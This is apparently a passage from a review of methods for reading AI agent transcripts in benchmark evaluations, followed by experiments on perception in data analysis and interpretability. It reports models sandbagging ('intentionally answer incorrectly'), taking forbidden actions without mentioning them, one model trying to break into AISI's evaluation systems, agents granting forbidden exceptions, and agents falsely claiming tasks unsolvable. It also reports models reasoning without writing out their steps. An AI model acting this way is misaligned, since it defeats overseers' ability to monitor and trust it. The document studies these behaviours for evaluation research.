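After this first reading, the researcher writes a rubric and gives it to an LLM judge. CAISI (2025) used a rubric with examples of what to include and exclude in each category, plus an "other" category for tricks nobody had anticipated. Three models applied it, and CAISI averaged their confidence. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes another approach, in which a model answers the same question about each transcript and then groups the answers by cause.

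The next step is to compare the judge's labels with human ones. Dubois and colleagues advise checking some of the transcripts that the judge did not flag, as well as those it did. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a behaviour, and the judge catches 90 of them but also flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. A researcher who reads only the flagged runs will discover the false alarms but not the ten runs that the judge missed.

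Kirgis and colleagues add that this check should use held-out transcripts where possible, as Tukey would have wanted. They could hardly do this on τ-Bench, where they had only 50 tasks, so they measured their judges on the whole benchmark, including the tasks they had used to develop the rubric. The judges may therefore do worse on other tasks.

The worked example in Dubois and colleagues has a similar weakness. Agents had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking tasks, and a few transcripts contained refusals. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals in other wording, so the researchers gave an LLM judge a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The judge agreed almost perfectly with human labels on whether an agent had refused (F1 = 0.998). But when the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents had given up and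 claimed that the task was unsolvable. They widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this, then tested the judge on the same validation set again.

By then the set was no longer held out, because the change was based on it. A high score like the 0.998 means that the judge applies a definition as the researchers do, but both can still overlook the same thing. Somebody had to read the transcripts to see that the definition was too narrow.

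Once the labels are reliable, Kirgis and colleagues advise counting how often the behaviour occurs in successful and in failed runs. CAISI's results show why this is useful. Every model it tested on one set of hacking puzzles tried at least once to guess the secret answer, but none guessed correctly. The guessing therefore did not inflate their scores, though it may be evidence about the models' habits.

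### Three objections

Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that evaluators should simply build better benchmarks by arguing that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. That is convincing for cases like the flood of random data on CVE-Bench, whose developers have since closed several loopholes. It is less convincing for some of the paper's own evidence, such as the dates of birth in τ-Bench, which a careful proofreader could have compared with the answer key before any agent took the test. But a simulated customer that misunderstands its instructions can only be caught in a conversation.

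Others object that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. From the sound τ-Bench tasks, they took 13 in which the customer presses for an exception to the policy, and had an LLM judge look for agents that gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant something the policy forbids. A defender of outcomes could fairly say that this calls for a separate test of resistance to pressure, but somebody first has to realise that such a test is needed.

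Failed runs can matter too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that no model could solve because AISI had misconfigured it. One model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A table of pass rates would record this run only as a failure. A security alert exposed the attempt, so reading transcripts is not the only way to catch such behaviour.

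The most practical objection is that LLM judges bring back the errors that log analysis was meant to remove, and cost money that could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also say that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs, but they don't measure this. About a third of GPT-5's flags in their own study were wrong, which supports part of the objection. People can correct such errors by hand on a benchmark of 50 tasks, but with thousands of transcripts they can check only a sample, so the result depends on how well they measure the judge's errors.

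### What the published cases leave out

A team is more likely to publish when it finds a broken scaffold than when it reads 300 transcripts and finds nothing wrong, so we can't estimate from the published cases what share of benchmarks have serious faults. Some of the researchers also have a stake in the method. Steinhardt's organisation makes Docent, which Kirgis and colleagues and the leaderboard team both used, and another of Kirgis's co-authors works at Meridian Labs, which helped build a similar tool.

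A few transcript reviews have found few problems, including CAISI's count for the bug-fixing benchmark. AISI also says it reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and that to its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. Kirgis and colleagues propose a public register of the problems found in each benchmark. The register would be more informative if it also listed the benchmarks that people had checked and found sound.

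The other limit is that a transcript contains only the reasoning that a model writes down. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" on physics questions because it expected a penalty for doing too well. If it had not written this, the wrong answer would have looked like an ordinary mistake. In AISI's study of cheating, models often took a forbidden action without mentioning it in their reasoning.

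This limit is becoming more serious. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps. The hardest of them would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it out, and they expect the trend to continue as models grow more intelligent.

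A transcript that omits an agent's reasoning still records the commands the agent ran and the errors it got back, so readers can find missing packages, leaked answers and disabled checks. They will have more trouble telling why the agent did something, or whether a wrong answer was an honest mistake.

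## Experiments on whether people see what is really there

Case reports cannot show how often a reader overlooks a fault or mistakes noise for a pattern, because counting these errors requires knowing beforehand what is in the data. Several teams have therefore made up datasets, asked people or AI models what they noticed, and compared the answers with what the datasets contained.

### A gorilla in the data

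Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, describe an experiment with invented figures for the body mass index (weight relative to height) and daily steps of 1,786 people. A plot of one against the other showed a gorilla waving. One group of students had to consider three hypotheses, such as that men and women differ in average daily steps, and say what else they could conclude from the data. The other group only had to say what they could conclude.

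Five of the 19 students with hypotheses noticed the gorilla (26%), compared with nine of the 14 without (64%). The students without hypotheses were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to notice it. Yanai and Lercher write that they were almost five times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Even that is uncertain, because there were so few students. The result passes the usual 5% test (P = 0.034), but in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculate that the data are only about six times as likely if hypotheses hinder discovery as if they make no difference. Someone who began undecided between the two should end up about 86% sure that hypotheses hinder discovery.

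The groups differed in more than their hypotheses. According to *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post that reprints the instructions, the first group had to choose statistical tests and calculate P-values. The other group's instructions included "Examine the data appropriately! What do you notice?" So the second group had less work to do and a stronger hint to look.

In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object to the conclusion itself. Like Gelman, they argue that nobody can explore data without some expectation. They add that a gorilla in health data is as irrelevant to the analyst as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. They think the students missed the gorilla because the experimenters distracted them, as a magician would, and that people told to look for something unusual would presumably find it.

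Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, reply that the distraction was the point of the experiment. They use "hypothesis" to mean an idea that someone sets out to test, not every background expectation. They say the gorilla only served to show whether students had plotted the data. This answers the remark about clouds well, but it narrows the finding. The experiment suggests that people with a specific question may skip the plot, and leaves open whether they would overlook something in a plot they did draw.

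In *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) showed 171 computer science students an invented plot of wealth and happiness. Richer people were happier within each age group but less happy across all ages combined. The students had to say whether the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness. Of the 119 who had expected a positive link before seeing the plot, 42 (35%) said yes, compared with 7 (13%) of the 52 who had expected a negative one.

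Yanai and Lercher consider "yes" the better answer, so in this case an expectation helped the students who held it. The experimenters did not assign the expectations at random, so some other difference between the students might explain part of the gap. Still, all the students looked at the same picture, and what they reported depended on what they had expected.

### What AI models notice in plots

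In February 2025, *Your AI can't see gorillas* tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the gorilla data, using the open-ended instructions. Both models made scatter plots, then reported averages and correlations without mentioning anything odd. When given the plot as an image and asked again, both noticed a strange pattern, but neither recognised a gorilla. This was one informal trial of each model, and both are now old.

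In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 described synthetic data more accurately when they received a scatter plot along with the numbers. They used a blank chart and a plot of different data as controls.

Posit, which makes data analysis software, has tracked newer models with a test called bluffbench (Posit, 2026). In the first version, the plots contradicted what a model would predict. For one plot, Posit altered a dataset so that larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones. None of the models reported this, and Claude Opus 4.5 described a "strong positive relationship". Scores rose sharply in spring 2026.

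The second version, from July 2026, uses subtler faults found in real data, such as a stuck sensor or missing values filled in along a straight line. A model gets full marks for mentioning the fault unprompted, and half marks for mentioning it only when the user asks what it sees. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. When Posit made the faults a little more obvious, models tended to point them out, so Posit thinks the models could not see the subtle ones. The models sometimes added an unrequested fitted line, and were then less likely to notice the fault.

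Newer models may do better. The test also provides little evidence about LLM judges, which read text. The failure in the first version is more relevant to them, because a judge could report the expected result instead of what is there, whether it is given a transcript or a plot.

### Patterns that were not there

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured the opposite error, seeing relationships that aren't there. They gave 28 university students up to 15 minutes to explore invented data about shoppers or sleepers with charting software, and asked them to write down any reliable observations. Because a program had generated the data, the experimenters knew which attributes were related. Over 60% of the students' observations were false.

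Nearly all the mistakes were false positives. Students reported an average of 4.25 relationships or differences, of which 3.25 did not exist. When they wrote that two things were unrelated, they were almost always right.

The experimenters also tracked the students' eyes and went through a recording of the session with each of them. They found that the average student made about 22 comparisons without reporting them, in addition to the five or six that led to a written observation. Uncounted comparisons like these make false alarms likely.

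The error rate was high partly because the data contained few real relationships. The program split the attributes into pairs and made the two attributes in each pair related, so only 6 of the 66 possible pairs in the 12-attribute shopping data were related. Someone who called randomly chosen pairs related would have been wrong 91% of the time, though this comparison is rough because many of the students' claims were about averages. We would expect a smaller share of claims to be false in data with more real relationships.

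Zgraggen and colleagues then put the observations through significance tests. Before testing, an average of 74% of each student's positive claims were false. Among claims that passed a test on the same data, 11% were false. That rate fell to about 5% or 6% when the experimenters generated fresh data, or when they used the old data but corrected for all comparisons, including unreported ones. Fresh data roughly halved the remaining errors, as Tukey would have predicted, but most of the improvement came from testing the claims on the original data.

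### Top-activating examples

Researchers who study activations can make both kinds of error. To find out what a unit in a network represents, they often run a large collection of text through the network, record how strongly the unit responds to each passage, and read the passages with the strongest responses, called the top-activating examples. If these are all about contract law, a researcher might conclude that the unit represents contract law.

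Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues gave an early warning about this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of the language model that Google released in 2018. They found that a unit's top examples in one dataset could suggest a clear concept, while its top examples in another dataset suggested a different one, so someone who read only one list would have had no reason to doubt the concept it suggested.

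One difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction, that is, a particular combination of activations across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find these directions. It describes the activations *x* at one point in the text as a sum of directions *d*, each with a strength *z*:

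x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

In a standard version, training minimises

(error in reconstructing x)² + λ × (sum of the strengths).

The second term penalises the use of many directions at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a model whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, the autoencoder might learn 73,728 directions but use only about 160 of them at any point in a text. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it stands for one concept. Nobody can read examples for all 73,728 features, so a language model usually reads each feature's top examples and writes a short description of the feature.

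### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* whether readable descriptions are evidence that a network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random parameters. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which highlighted words had activated it.

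In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers replaced each word in the trained network's input with new noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell nearly to the level of guessing.

This suggests that much of the readability comes from the text. A random network still responds consistently to a given word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "because", and the description "responds to *because*" will be correct. But a correct description doesn't show that the network learned the feature in training.

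Heap and colleagues counted how many different words activated each feature, a simpler measure that revealed a difference between the networks that the aggregate metric had hidden. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

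Some results do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between the two in the smaller Pythia models, and they cite earlier work in which readability scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. In another study they cite, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something in trained models, but argue that a high average score cannot establish that they do.

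In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, they chose the directions at random and allowed each to move only a little during training. This version scored 0.87 on the readability test, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It also scored within 0.03 of the normal one on two other tests, one of picking out concepts such as sentiment and one of editing facts in the model.

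That is less damaging than it sounds, because "a little" still allowed a large change. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can obey this rule and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept at right angles to where it started. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The training could therefore have found a good deal of real structure.

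A version with completely fixed random directions is a fairer comparison. It matched a normal autoencoder at picking out concepts in one setting (0.70 each), but did worse at editing facts (about 0.6 against 0.73) and much worse at reconstructing the activations (0.58 against 0.85).

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check the answers as Zgraggen's team did. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

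### Comparing with data that has no structure

The experiments with random networks test what a procedure produces when there is nothing to find, and the same test works for plots. The statisticians Andreas Buja, Hadley Wickham and colleagues proposed a version called the lineup. An analyst hides the real plot among 19 plots of data without the supposed pattern, made, for example, by shuffling one column to remove any connection with the other. A viewer who has not seen the real plot must pick the one that looks different. If the real data has no pattern either, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, which matches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

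A lineup can also show how well a type of plot reveals faults in data. Correll, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Looks Good To Me*, made 19 "innocent" charts from random samples and a "guilty" one in which 20% of the values were identical. Viewers found the guilty chart 35% of the time when the charts were smooth density curves, and 85% when they were dot plots. Both rates are well above the 5% expected from guessing, but a team using only density curves would usually have missed the fault.

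A random network serves the same purpose as the 19 innocent charts. The choice of comparison matters because each one removes a different kind of structure. Heap's trained network looked impressive when the comparison replaced the words with noise, but often did not when it kept the words and randomized the network's parameters. The first comparison tests whether the features reflect anything at all, and the second tests whether they reflect something the network learned.

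A similar test is possible with transcripts. Suppose five of ten runs failed, and a researcher thinks the agent apologised more in those five. A colleague could remove the outcomes and ask a new reader to pick the five runs with the most apologies. A reader who guessed at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five failures. The test would guard against imagining a difference between these runs, but the researcher would still need new runs to learn whether the difference holds more generally.

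For activations, researchers should also look beyond the top examples. In the test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model writes its description from up to 15 top-activating passages. A second copy then tries to apply it to 50 passages that activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that do not activate it. Suppose the description is "contract law", but this fits only the strongest fifth of the activating passages. Even with no false alarms, the score would be

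(10 + 50) / 100 = 0.60,

barely better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Nanda's rule about including random examples protects readers in the same way.

The test is worse at catching descriptions that are too broad. If a feature responds only to contracts, the description "legal text" would still score well, because few of the 50 random passages would be about other areas of law. A stricter test would include court judgments and statutes that do not activate the feature. The passages may also all come from one collection, so researchers would need a second collection to detect the illusion that Bolukbasi's team described.

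### From students to people who read transcripts

None of these experiments tested people who read transcripts, and most of the human subjects were students. But expertise does not fully protect people from error. Felin and colleagues cite a study in which expert radiologists searched lung scans for nodules that might be cancer. The scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. Yanai and Lercher cite a study in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and some reached contradictory results.

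The radiologists' figure doesn't apply directly to transcripts, but a similar error rate would greatly increase the number someone has to read. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, a reader who noticed it only 17% of the time would need about 1,760 transcripts for a 95% chance of catching it, compared with about 300 for a reader who always noticed it.

People who read transcripts with a finished rubric are in much the same position as the students with hypotheses. The gorilla experiment therefore supports the advice to read some transcripts before writing the rubric, but only modestly, because it was small.

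The high rate of false insights applies to some uses of transcripts more than others. Zgraggen's students made general claims, for example that older people sleep less. A reader of transcripts could easily imagine a similar general pattern, such as agents failing more often after a long error message. A claim that an agent deleted its tests in one run is safer, because anyone can check it.

The activation studies used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. In Heap's experiments, the gap between trained and random networks was smaller in larger models, so there is no obvious reason to expect the problem to disappear with scale.

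A direct test with transcripts would be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could plant known faults in some transcripts, leave others clean, and count the faults that readers missed and the ones they imagined.
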